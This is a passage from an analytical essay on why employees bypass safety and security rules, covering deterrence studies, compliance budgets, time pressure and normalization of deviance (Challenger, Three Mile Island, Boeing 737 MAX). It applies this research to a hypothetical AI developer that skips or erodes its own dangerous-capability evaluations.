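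The correlation for severity of penalty was 0.24 in studies of behaviour without malicious intent and 0.40 where the behaviour was at least partly malicious. A bypass at an AI developer would usually be closer to the non-malicious kind. The correlation for certainty of detection was 0.56 in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, such as China, and 0.29 in countries such as the United States. If that pattern extends to AI developers, the prospect of detection would deter Chinese staff more than American staff.

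Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot reviewed a broader set of 95 papers on security compliance in 2019. According to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an online table of 53 publications, they found medium effects (between 0.30 and 0.50) for both the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment. These effects roughly match Trang and Brendel's result for formal penalties, but the two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

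### Why the results conflict

Individual studies disagree much more than these averages suggest. Siponen and colleagues found 67 empirical studies that tested whether sanctions deter people. Of these, 26 fully supported the theory, 27 partly supported it and 14 did not support it.

Some of this disagreement is chance. Trang and Brendel's studies had between 71 and 613 respondents, and a survey of 100 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time. Results also differ because researchers include different rival explanations in their models. In the *summary of prior studies*, for example, Guo and Yuan found that the organisation's sanctions no longer had an effect once they included the disapproval of the workgroup and of the person's own conscience. In Son's survey, sanctions lost their effect once he included whether employees thought the rules were legitimate and shared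 the values behind them.

Past experience of punishment may also matter. Aurigemma and Mattson (2017), in *Deterrence and punishment experience impacts on ISP compliance attitudes*, surveyed 239 employees and argue that researchers should look separately at people who have already been punished. Someone who has had a mild reprimand knows what the penalty is like, while a colleague who has never been punished has to imagine it.

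A more basic complaint is that most surveys measure the sanctions people expect rather than those their employer imposes. Respondents typically say whether they agree that they would face severe sanctions for some act. Someone who expects an awkward meeting may tick "agree", as may someone who expects dismissal.

A defender can argue that expectations are the right thing to measure, since people aren't deterred by a camera they don't know about. Gibbs thought that punishment works through people's perception of it. But a manager can only change the actual penalties and monitoring, and these surveys don't show how much expectations would change as a result. The link could also run the other way, because conscientious employees may assume that their employer enforces the rules they take seriously.

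### What employees did

Of the 53 publications in the table, 49 used only self-reported data. The few researchers who recorded behaviour mostly studied cyberloafing, the personal use of the internet at work.

*Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders* (Shepherd and Mejias, 2016) used a company's own logs to measure staff's private internet use. A mild reminder that the internet was for business use cut private use by 12 per cent, but it returned to its old level after a week. About a year later, the company sent a sterner reminder that it was monitoring staff and would penalise violations. Private use fell by 33 per cent and was still below its earlier level three weeks later. Because the sterner reminder mentioned both monitoring and penalties, the study can't separate the effect of the certainty of punishment from that of its severity.

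Hensel and Kacprzak (2021), also in the table, found that punishing violators changed the behaviour of both the people punished and their colleagues. This is some evidence for both specific and general deterrence. The effect lasted for the three months their data covered, but the study had no control group.

Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, followed employees for longer. Monitoring reduced cyberloafing at first, partly because it made employees worry about sanctions, but this effect had disappeared four months later. Perhaps employees had learned by then that people who ignored the monitoring weren't punished.

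*Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2020) is the only field experiment Siponen and colleagues found that tested whether punishment reduces actual policy violations. Its results suggested that employees punished for falling for a phishing email learned not to fall for the next one. People usually fall for phishing by mistake, so this is weak evidence about deliberate bypassing.

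These studies suggest that a believable threat changes what people do for weeks and perhaps months. But private browsing is a trivial offence, and an engineer gains much more from meeting a launch date than from browsing.

### Auditors with a career to lose

If an ordinary reprimand doesn't deter people who have an excuse for breaking a rule, the threat of losing their career might. The future auditors in Trinkle and colleagues' study were accounting students who had learned about this threat in their courses.

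In the story they read, a supervisor tells an auditor to alter his working papers by removing or playing down the weaknesses he has found. Each student received three randomly chosen versions, which varied in the chance of detection, the severity of the punishment and the auditor's private excuse, if any. The students rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to alter the papers and how likely another auditor would be to do so, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. After removing incomplete and careless responses, the researchers had 304 answers from 104 students.

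| Change to the story | Effect on the 1-to-5 rating |
|---|---|
| Punishment is severe but detection unlikely | −0.54 |
| Detection is likely but punishment minimal | −0.41 |
| Detection is likely and punishment severe | −1.06 |
| "My supervisor told me to, so I have no control" | +0.36 |
| "Otherwise my firm will lose the client" | +0.22 (not statistically significant) |

The other three excuses had smaller effects, and none was statistically significant. The rating was about 3.1 when detection was unlikely, punishment was minimal and the auditor had no excuse. Likely detection and severe punishment lowered it to about 2.1, and denying responsibility would raise it to about 2.4, reversing about a third of the drop.

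This is stronger evidence about cause than an ordinary survey, because the researchers assigned the threats and excuses at random. It also suggests that people don't multiply the chance of detection by the severity of the penalty, as the simple model assumes. If they did, a severe penalty would matter little when detection was unlikely, and the two threats together would have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Here the separate effects add up to −0.95, close to the combined −1.06. A five-point scale is a crude test of this, but the students seem to have responded somewhat to each threat by itself.

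The study is less convincing on the question in its title, whether excuses still work when the penalty is extreme. In half of the possible combinations of threats, the story described the punishment as minimal, which seems inconsistent with a career-ending offence. The researchers also estimated one average effect for each excuse across all the stories. To answer their question, they needed to compare each excuse's effect under a severe, likely penalty with its effect under a weak one.

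The finding about the supervisor is also fragile. When the researchers used only students' ratings of themselves, the effect of denying responsibility was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had averaged these with students' ratings of other auditors because students probably rated themselves too favourably, giving themselves an average of 2.1 and other auditors 3.4. Trinkle and colleagues also acknowledge that students reading a story are in a different position from practising auditors with financial commitments.

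### Detection and punishment at an AI developer

All of this evidence comes from ordinary workplaces and a university accounting course, so its application to AI developers is an inference.

The chance of detection would depend heavily on the kind of bypass. A borrowed login leaves a trace in the access logs, and an unreviewed change is easy to find. But if a manager relabels Heron as an update, only someone who knows the model well would object. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to outweigh the engineer's $5,000 benefit, and no employer could impose that on her.

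Companies may not look very hard for violations. Straub and Nance (1990), in *Discovering and Disciplining Computer Abuse in Organizations*, surveyed 1,063 members of a data-processing association and found that organisations discovered abuse less often through deliberate detection than by other means. Some perpetrators hid both their identity and what they had done. Raddatz, Marett and Trinkle (2020), in *The impact of awareness of being monitored on computer usage policy compliance*, concluded from a survey that penalties may work only to the extent that the organisation can detect violations. At an AI developer, the people most likely to spot a relabelled model are the colleagues who built it, and they may want the launch as much as the manager does.

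Penalties deter less when a manager requests the violation. Suppose Larkspur's director, who would normally discipline the engineer, asks her to skip the review. He is very unlikely to punish her for agreeing. Her only risk is that someone above him objects later, so her penalty might fall from $40,000 to $4,000. Even if detection were certain, the expected penalty would then be less than her $5,000 benefit, so more monitoring would not deter her. Refusing the director may also have consequences for her, which the simple model leaves out.

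Hardly anyone inside a company can punish its leaders for their decisions. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive makes the release decision. Any penalty would have to come from the board or, where the law provides for one, from a regulator or court.

Threats may also work better on some staff than on others. In a 2010 survey by Li and colleagues, listed in the table of prior studies, severe sanctions deterred private internet use only among employees who saw little wrong with it. Among employees with moderate or strong personal objections, those who expected harsh sanctions were less inclined to comply. An AI developer whose engineers mostly believe in safety testing could gain little from threatening them, and might even make them care less by annoying them.

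### Whether heavier penalties would hide problems

On Monday, after skipping the review, the engineer realises that Heron has a flaw the reviewer would have caught. Larkspur cuts the penalty to a tenth for people who own up, so reporting the flaw would cost her $4,000, while the expected penalty for keeping quiet is still $2,000. She reports it because a clear conscience is worth $3,000 to her, which is more than the $2,000 she would save by keeping quiet.

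Suppose Larkspur had tripled the full penalty to $120,000, and she skipped the review anyway because a larger bonus was at stake. Admitting it would cost her $12,000, while staying silent would cost her an expected $6,000. She says nothing because the $6,000 she expects to save is worth more to her than a clear conscience. The heavier penalty may have stopped other engineers from skipping their reviews, but her silence keeps Larkspur from learning about a flaw it needs to know about.

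Staff could also leave honest mistakes unreported if they doubt that an investigator would believe them. Colleagues who notice a bypass may hesitate to report a friend who would lose her job. If fewer people speak up, detection becomes less likely and the penalty deters less, as in the last row of the first table.

The office research gives this worry some indirect support. Jiang and colleagues found that monitoring made employees less willing to do helpful things outside their formal duties, which arguably include reporting a problem that nobody else has noticed. After four months, the reduction in cyberloafing had disappeared, but the loss of goodwill towards the organisation remained. Siponen and colleagues also describe a case study of a United Nations medical research centre that imposed heavy controls after a computer crime. Staff uninvolved in the crime felt alienated, and most of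 the research projects finished late and over budget. Neither study measured whether people concealed problems, so the danger is plausible but its size is unknown from this evidence.

### The defenders' reply

A defender of the theory can accept much of this and still recommend deterrence, but with certain detection and mild penalties. Suppose Larkspur audits half of all releases and sets the penalty at $12,000. The expected penalty is $6,000, the same as when the company tripled the $40,000 penalty, so the engineer waits for the review. If she has made a mistake, she also has a reason to report it, because reporting costs her $1,200 and staying silent costs her an expected $6,000. Larkspur would have to limit the discount to honest mistakes and to problems that staff report before release. Otherwise she could skip the review on Friday, confess on Monday and still gain $3,800.

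Defenders also blame some of the disappointing results on employers. Siponen and colleagues note that if a company never punishes people for leaving their computers unlocked, and its staff know this, the theory predicts they will keep doing it. They also reject the argument that deterrence applies only to crime, since a bank or a navy may take seriously a violation that a university ignores. The point about unpunished violations is fair, but defenders can use it to explain away any result that contradicts the theory. To prevent this, researchers would need to record how often each employer punishes people, separately from what its staff expect.

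A defender of this view would punish the director who asks for the skipped review, and would give the power to punish him to someone who doesn't report to him. Research on corporate crime is more relevant here than research on passwords, because it covers offences by companies as well as by individuals. *What Works?*, a review of that research, found that most single measures had no significant deterrent effect, but that studies of combined measures found a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The review suggests that regulators could substantially reduce offending with regular inspections and some cooperation with or education of the industry. To get the same effect on its own launch decisions, a developer would have to let in an inspector whom its leaders couldn't overrule or dismiss.

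## The view that deadlines and workload make rules unaffordable

Some researchers think that staff break protective rules mainly because following them takes more time and effort than they can spare. Larkspur's engineer may have no excuse ready and may expect her director to find out, but she has a launch on Friday and not enough time to follow every rule. If most violations are like this, they are a reasonable response to rules that take too much time and effort, and a company should change the rules or the workload rather than try to change the staff.

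The computer scientist Angela Sasse and her colleagues at University College London have done much to develop this view. In *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) argue that organisations set high targets for both productivity and security and leave staff to resolve the conflicts. Staff usually choose productivity, because that is what their employer rewards. They mention a company that threatens instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules, but would have to dismiss half its workforce every month to carry out the threat. When so many staff break the rules, the rules themselves are probably at fault, though a believer in deterrence might blame the company for never enforcing them.

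### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that people weigh the actual and expected drawbacks and benefits of complying. They called the effort an employee is willing to put into complying the "compliance budget", and advised companies to manage it as carefully as a financial budget.

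An employee puts her main job first because her manager judges her on it. Each protective rule takes time or concentration away from that job, or makes her spend a day waiting for an approval. She accepts this while the burden seems small or the benefit seems worth it. But the burdens add up over the day, and once they reach her limit, she starts to skip rules that she would have followed if they had been the only ones.

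Sasse's slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, add that the perceived burden of a rule matters more than its measurable burden. A ten-minute form that interrupts an engineer's work may therefore use up more of her willingness to comply than a half-hour test that runs in the background. A manager who reviews the rules one at a time could also find each of them reasonable and miss that together they are too much.

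### Forty hours before launch

On the Monday before Heron's launch, the Larkspur team has 40 hours of staff time left. Fixing the faults customers have complained about will take 30 hours, which leaves 10 for checks, but the rules require 22. The table lists the checks in the order the team would probably do them.

| Check | Staff hours | Running total | What happens by Friday if the team drops it |
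|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals for access to the weights | 1 | 1 | The system locks the team out |
| Code review | 4 | 5 | Heron may crash on launch day |
| Safety report | 3 | 8 | Customers notice that it is missing |
| Reading the red team's logs | 6 | 14 | Probably nothing |
| Biological-weapons evaluation | 8 | 22 | Probably nothing |

The team finishes the first three checks in 8 hours, spends its last 2 hours skimming the logs and never gets to the biological weapons evaluation, the check that matters most to the public. It skips the evaluation because it takes the longest and because the people it protects are strangers who won't complain on Friday, not because anyone has decided that biological weapons are unimportant.

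Suppose Larkspur now postpones the launch and gives the team 12 more hours, enough for everything. If time were the only limit, the team would do all 22 hours of checks. But a compliance budget is about what people are willing to spend, which may be less than the time they have. If this team will put up with only 14 hours of checks for any launch, it will read the logs properly and still skip the evaluation. Larkspur would also have to make the checks cheaper, for example by using better tools to cut the logs and the evaluation to 3 hours each. That would bring the total down to 14. (Researchers have run trials of easier procedures in ordinary workplaces.)

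The example assumes that the team chooses the order. Larkspur could change that by making the release system block Heron from shipping without an evaluation result, just as it blocks access to the weights without approval. The team would then have to drop something else or tell someone that it can't finish by Friday.

### What employees choose under a deadline

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse used 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey of 1,256 employees to sort violations into three kinds. Sometimes staff could follow the rule, but only with a lot of time or effort. Sometimes they saw little point in it, often because they misunderstood the risk. And sometimes they couldn't follow it at all, for instance because the company's encrypted USB sticks were too small for the files.

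Half the interviewees shared passwords so that colleagues could get into a system quickly, and 53 per cent had used unencrypted USB sticks for data they considered sensitive. In one of the survey's scenarios, a group has to share many files before a deadline, but some members lack permission to open them, and getting it takes about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6 per cent, was to email the whole restricted archive to everyone in the group. The people who chose it rated its severity 4 out of 5, so they knew it was a serious breach. Most people who commented on the scenario said that missing the deadline would certainly cause harm, while breaking the rule only might.

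That is good evidence of how people reason about a deadline, but poor evidence of how many would break the rule, because all four responses the researchers offered involved breaking it. Somebody who would have waited a week for permission had no way to say so. An even split would have given each response 25 per cent, so 32.6 per cent is not an overwhelming preference.

### Shadow security

Staff who find a rule unworkable may still try to serve its purpose. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. All 118 knew they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many of the same people described breaking the rules. They often replaced the official procedure with one of their own, which the researchers called shadow security.

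| What got in the way | Interviewees | An example of what staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Security tools blocked the task | 53 | Asked senders to disguise a file as another type so that it would get through |
| The official way was slower | 47 | Used an unencrypted USB stick and deleted the file afterwards |
| IT support was slow | 38 | Used a colleague's login |
| There were too many passwords to remember | 37 | Wrote them down and took some care of the paper |
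| Staff couldn't get information when they needed it | 28 | Let a colleague into their email while they were away |

One interviewee described a new team member who waited about four months for access and used other people's logins in the meantime. By the time his own access came through, he was about to leave the team. His only alternative seems to have been not working for those four months.

These employees seem to fit Sykes and Matza's description of people who break rules they believe in. But Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse attribute the violations to the time and effort the rules take. They think a company can learn from workarounds where a rule doesn't fit the work, and roughly what staff think a workable rule would look like. Eight interviewees said they had reported security problems and that nothing seemed to come of it.

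The counts may be biased. The company recruited the interviewees through its newsletter, with encouragement from its head of information security, and employees who didn't care about security probably didn't volunteer. The interviewers didn't press people to admit to violations, so some may not have mentioned them. The study also isn't independent of the 2013 paper, which used a first analysis of the same interviews.

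A safeguard that an employee improvises can fail without the employee knowing. People who delete a file from a USB stick often believe the file is gone, but anyone who finds the stick can easily recover it. An AI developer could have the same problem with its evaluations. Larkspur's engineer, who has no time for the biological-weapons test, might instead spend half an hour asking Heron about dangerous pathogens. She would be sincerely trying to protect the public, but unless she is a biologist, she may not recognise a dangerous answer.

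Software companies are beginning to have similar trouble with their rules on chatbots. For *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers at 11 companies. They concluded that strict technical controls such as firewalls are easier to enforce than rules that rely on trust, but may lead to workarounds. Some managers admitted that they had little control over which tools their engineers used, and two companies offered a safer chatbot instead of relying on a ban. None of the 11 companies trains large AI models, but their engineers do similar work to engineers at companies that do.

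### Research on time pressure

If rules fail because staff are short of time, people under more time pressure should break them more often. *The impact of time pressure on cybersecurity behaviour* (Chowdhury, Adam and Skinner, 2019) reviewed 21 studies and called research on the subject scant. Some of the same researchers later interviewed office workers, security experts and private users. They found that the effect of time pressure depends on the workplace, the person and the task, according to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021).

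Most of the evidence is correlational. In *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links*, Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues (2020) studied American hospital staff after a security company had sent them fake phishing emails. About six weeks later, they surveyed staff who had clicked and staff who hadn't, and received 397 responses complete enough to use. Staff who felt busy, rushed or pressured were more likely to have clicked (standardised coefficient 0.16). How strongly staff said they intended to follow the security policy was not significantly related to whether they clicked.

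This is a problem for the many scenario surveys that measure only intention, but intention predicted clicking poorly here because nearly everyone said they intended to follow the rules. The average answer was 6.7 out of 7, so the answers did little to distinguish those who clicked from those who didn't. Workload didn't explain much either, since the researchers' whole model accounted for only 4.4 per cent of the variation in clicking.

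As in other phishing studies, most of the clicks were probably mistakes. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a research review, describes how people who concentrate on a main task fail to notice things outside it, and security is seldom the main task. An overworked engineer may therefore overlook a warning in a test result, but that isn't evidence that she would choose to skip the test.

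Gerdenitsch, Wurhofer and Tscheligi (2023) surveyed 214 employees of four public organisations for *Working conditions and cybersecurity*. Employees who knew more about security reported following the rules more, but the link was weaker among those under time pressure. The budget theory predicts this, because knowing how to do a check doesn't help someone who has no time to do it.

Cyber Florida's *UCF research stress prompts poor cyber habits* describes a University of Central Florida study that asked remote workers directly about bypassing security policies. Of about 330 workers, 67 per cent had bypassed their employer's policies at least once, and the chance on any given task was about 5 per cent. The researchers linked this to stress. Given these figures, most staff can be occasional rule-breakers while following the rules nearly all the time. If everyone bypassed a rule at random on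 one task in 20, about two-thirds of them would have done so at least once after 22 tasks.

### Experiments with a clock

Experiments can show whether hurry makes people break rules, but few researchers have put people under real time pressure and recorded whether they follow a security rule. Pfaff, Rampold and colleagues (2024), in *Between Habit and Control*, designed an experiment in which participants read a security policy and then answer eight emails, four of which ask them to break it. In one, a colleague whose presentation starts in half an hour asks for their login. In a pilot with 37 people, the task took 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The experiment therefore gives one randomly chosen group a limit of 8 minutes, which should force about 84 per cent of people to hurry, and gives the other group no limit.

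The researchers expect people in the hurried group to break the policy more often, and to be influenced less by the likelihood of detection and more by habit. If they are right, a threat of punishment would work worst in launch week, when an AI developer most needs it. However, their scoring could mislead them because they count an email that someone had no time to answer as missing data. A hurried participant who puts off the awkward requests and never reaches them hasn't broken the policy, but the results would not include her.

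In experiments so far, hurry doesn't seem to make people dishonest. In *Does the truth come naturally?* (2016), 1,013 people had to decide whether to deceive someone. Some had to decide quickly and took about 10 seconds, while others had to wait first and took about 32. Of the hurried participants, 56.7 per cent were honest, compared with 44.2 per cent of those who waited. *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017) reports almost no difference, with 82.3 per cent honest under time pressure and 84.1 per cent without it.

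These results count against the idea that pressure simply weakens people's morals, although a few seconds in a game are very different from a week before a launch. The results fit the budget theory better, since an engineer who skips a check for lack of time hasn't necessarily become less honest.

Other experiments measured how well people work in a hurry, which is relevant to the shortened model testing that journalists have reported at OpenAI. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which people tested software by hand. Under time pressure they were less effective but more efficient, meaning roughly that they found fewer faults in total but more per hour. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). In an experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith, people choosing software under time pressure concentrated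 on general topics, while those with more time put more effort into the details.

If red teams are similar, cutting Heron's test from two weeks to three days would lose some of the findings, but a smaller share of them than of the time. A manager could use this to defend the shorter test, but the faults that a hurried tester misses may be the ones that take close attention to find. With a dangerous model, one missed fault could matter more than all the others.

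### Stress that comes from the rules themselves

Protective rules can themselves be stressful, which adds to the pressure of deadlines. In *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014) surveyed 539 employees about "security-related stress", which comes from rules that demand too much work, are hard to understand, or are uncertain, for example because they keep changing. More stressed employees were more likely to disengage morally, which means persuading themselves that their usual standards don't apply. Those who disengaged were more inclined to break the rules.

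The researchers explain this as a way of coping. An engineer who can't shorten the launch procedure can stop feeling bad about skipping part of it. In *Technostress and its influence on employee information security policy compliance*, Nasirpouri Shadbad and Biros (2022) similarly found that stress from using technology at work in general went with more rationalizing and more violations.

These studies connect the workload view with the view that people rely on excuses, but the link could also run the other way. Someone who has already decided to ignore the rules has a good reason to call them confusing and excessive, and a survey can't easily distinguish her complaint from that of a colleague who is struggling to follow them.

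### When the rule should change

Sometimes the complaint about a rule is correct. Soliman and Mohammadnazar (2022), in *New Insights into the Justifiability of Organizational Information Security Policy Noncompliance*, interviewed 18 employees of a Nordic university, from administrators to professors, about why they broke its security policy. Much of the discussion was about a ban on all private use of work computers. Half the interviewees said breaking the rules was necessary. One said he would have to carry a second computer everywhere to obey the ban completely, just to look at the occasional web page.

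Soliman and Mohammadnazar think it could be a mistake to train these employees to stop making excuses, as a trainer who follows the theory of neutralization might do. They suggest treating each justification as provisional until someone has judged it, drawing on Sykes and Matza's comparison of excuses with pleas in court. They argue that the ban did more harm than good at this university, because staff worked flexible hours and the risk from private browsing didn't outweigh the benefits. They didn't measure that risk, though, so their verdict on the rule is also a matter of judgment.

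Eight of the 18 said that the rule might suit other organisations but not theirs, and eight said that they followed their own rules, which had kept them out of trouble so far. An engineer at an AI developer could say either about an evaluation written for an older kind of model. She might be right that the evaluation no longer measures anything useful. But Soliman and Mohammadnazar's comparison with a court also implies that somebody else should decide, and an engineer with a launch on Friday has a reason to want the evaluation skipped.

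### "There was no time"

Suppose Larkspur investigates the missing evaluation and the engineer says, "There was no time." Siponen and Vance would call this the defence of necessity, but Sasse and her colleagues might see it as an accurate description of a team that had 10 hours to do 22 hours of checks.

Existing surveys can't show whether deadlines are an excuse or a real constraint. Siponen and Vance's respondents were more willing to break a rule if they accepted a tight deadline as a justification, but both people making excuses and people whose deadlines really are too tight would answer that way. Telling them apart requires knowing how much time the respondents had.

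Larkspur could check this by recording the spare hours before each of its next 20 launches. If teams skipped the evaluation before 8 of the 10 busiest launches but only 1 of the 10 quietest, the shortage of time would probably be real. If they skipped it before 8 of the busiest and 7 of the quietest, the shortage would look much more like an excuse. Giving extra hours to randomly chosen teams would be a better test, because busy weeks may also bring larger bonuses and more impatient directors.

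Extra time alone wouldn't be a complete test, because a team can have enough hours and still have run out of patience. Larkspur could also cut the evaluation from 8 hours of staff time to 20 minutes. A team that had skipped it because it took too much time or patience would probably start running it. If a team still skipped it and blamed a lack of time, few people would believe the explanation.

Both accounts could also be true of the same person. If D'Arcy and colleagues are right that overload makes people readier to excuse themselves, extra hours would reduce skipping partly by removing the need for an excuse. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to measure how readily staff accept excuses before and after the change. If staff skip fewer evaluations but accept excuses as readily as before, the workload must have been affecting them directly.

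### When strangers bear the risk

A rule can be burdensome for the people who follow it and still be worth having. The case for treating violations as reasonable is most convincing when the people who follow a rule are also the people it protects. If a university's staff waste more time on a browsing rule than the university could lose without it, the university should drop the rule. But an AI developer's evaluations mainly protect people outside the company, who have no say in its launch dates.

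Suppose that waiting two days for the evaluation would cost Larkspur $200,000, and that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the evaluation would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected benefit is

$100 billion ÷ 100,000 = $1 million,

which is five times the cost. But if Larkspur is worth only $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, however large the disaster. Its own expected benefit from the evaluation is therefore only $10,000, and skipping it looks sensible from inside the company. The engineer has even less of her own money at stake. Everyone at Larkspur could weigh the costs and benefits to themselves correctly and still make the wrong decision for the public.

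The probability in this example is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for a real model. Staff could also use the size of a possible disaster to defend any safety rule, even a useless one. An evaluation that can't detect the danger prevents nothing, so its expected benefit is zero however bad the disaster would be.

Defenders of the workload view can accept all this, because a team that has 10 hours for 22 hours of checks will leave 12 hours of them undone, even if every check is valuable to the public. If the evaluation is worth $1 million, Larkspur should pay someone to run it or move the launch.

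## The view that organisations teach their staff to treat bypass as normal

Some sociologists and safety researchers think that dangerous rule-breaking often starts because staff in some organisations learn from their managers and colleagues that certain rules don't really matter. If Larkspur paid someone to run the biological-weapons evaluation and the team still launched Heron without waiting for the result, lack of time would no longer explain the decision. Perhaps nobody on the team has ever seen a launch wait for an evaluation. In that case, Larkspur would gain little by replacing the engineer, because her successor would soon learn the same thing.

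The best-known version of this view is the normalization of deviance, the slow acceptance of departures from a safety standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It differs from the theory of excuses in that people no longer need a reason to depart from the standard once doing so has become normal, whereas someone who uses a neutralization technique still accepts the rule and needs a reason to break it.

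### The O-rings

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them so that hot gas couldn't escape. The designers expected that the gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated and concluded that a ring would still seal with deeper damage than this, so they judged the risk acceptable. More rings were damaged on later flights, and in 1985 the gas even damaged a back-up ring. Each time, the engineers and managers found a technical argument for flying again.

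Vaughan found the same sequence repeated over several years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially reported it, analysed it and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew and returned. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, note that the engineers documented the damage openly, but that people took each safe flight as further evidence that the shuttle was safe. The standard had originally allowed no damage, but it shifted to allow damage that the engineers could explain.

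The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. There were 24 of them before Challenger. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

(1 − 0.04)²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

So a shuttle that dangerous would have produced the same record more than a third of the time. Even a shuttle with a 12 per cent chance of disaster per launch would have produced it about once in 20 times. An AI developer's record is even weaker evidence, because each new model is more capable than the last. Larkspur can infer almost nothing about a model with extensive knowledge of biology from ten harmless releases of models that had little.

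### The night before the launch

In an emergency teleconference with NASA on 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the O-rings might fail in the cold. NASA's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection. Challenger launched the next day and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

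Barkett and colleagues say that a launch schedule that had already slipped several times gradually reversed the burden of proof. Engineers originally had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to delay it had to show that it was unsafe.

The difference matters most when nobody is sure. Suppose a reviewer at Larkspur thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Heron is dangerous. If Larkspur launches only when its reviewers are at least 99 per cent sure that a model is safe, it holds Heron back. If it launches unless they are at least 90 per cent sure that a model is dangerous, it launches Heron, even if the reviewer is just as honest and just as worried. Under that rule, it would also launch a model with an 80 per cent chance of being dangerous.

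Another explanation of that night is that the engineers argued their case badly. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 flights and found damage on all four with a ring temperature of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but a chart of all 24 flights might have persuaded NASA to wait.

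Vaughan's supporters can reply that the engineers needed such a chart only because they had to prove the danger. No shuttle had ever flown in weather that cold, which would have been reason enough to wait if NASA had still been asking for proof of safety.

Vaughan thought NASA's managers sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe. She rejected the idea that they were "amoral calculators" who knew they were breaking the rules and decided it was worth it. If she is right, heavier penalties would not have saved Challenger, because penalties deter only people who think they are breaking a rule.

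### Four mechanisms, from NASA to AI

Barkett and colleagues apply the theory to AI developers. They add two other disasters, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They use all three disasters to illustrate four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Example from an earlier disaster | What Barkett and colleagues see at AI developers |
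|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed schedule put the burden of proof on those who urged caution | Companies race each other, as do the United States and China, so an evaluation that might delay a release looks like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Each model released without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
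| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators dealt with faults informally, so people who could have acted never heard about them | A safety team's findings may not reach or influence the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee | Developers write, run and enforce the evaluations that are meant to restrain them |

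Structural secrecy is the loss of information that occurs when teams do different jobs and report to different managers, even if nobody is keeping a secret. At Three Mile Island, operators had learned to work around minor faults without reporting them, since they couldn't treat every fault as a crisis. The workarounds resembled the shadow security that Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse found among office workers, and were effective until several faults combined in a way nobody had trained for. A valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a wrong idea of what was happening in the reactor.

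The Boeing case resembles the relabelling of Heron as an update. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing chose to modify the 737, which it could certify as a variant of an old aircraft. This saved its customers expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. In both crashes, faulty sensor data led the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't override it.

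### Drift without rule-breaking

Barkett and colleagues claim that normalization happens through following rules rather than breaking them, so an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster.

Larkspur could do this with its biological-weapons evaluation. Its rules require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 20. When a model scores 22, the team reviews the answers, decides that two questions were too easy and raises the limit to 25. The safety committee approves the change. The next model scores 27, and the team finds another reasonable argument for raising the limit to 30. Heron then scores 29 and goes on sale without the extra safeguards. Every form is complete and nobody has knowingly skipped or relabelled anything, so a count of bypasses would be zero. Adding another form wouldn't help, because the team would complete that one too.

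This is a weakness in any attempt to judge a developer by its paperwork. It also makes authorised exceptions less reassuring, since NASA had a written waiver from the right person before the Challenger launch. But Barkett and colleagues overstate the point. Their description fits Challenger and the 737 MAX better than Three Mile Island. They report that operators there had moved a long way from the written procedures, which is ordinary rule-breaking.

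It may also be hard to tell whether a team is drifting or learning. If the two questions really were too easy, raising Larkspur's limit to 25 made the evaluation more accurate. One way to check would be to give the old answers to biologists who don't know which limit the team wants. Another would be to see whether the team ever finds an argument for lowering the limit.

### How strong the argument is

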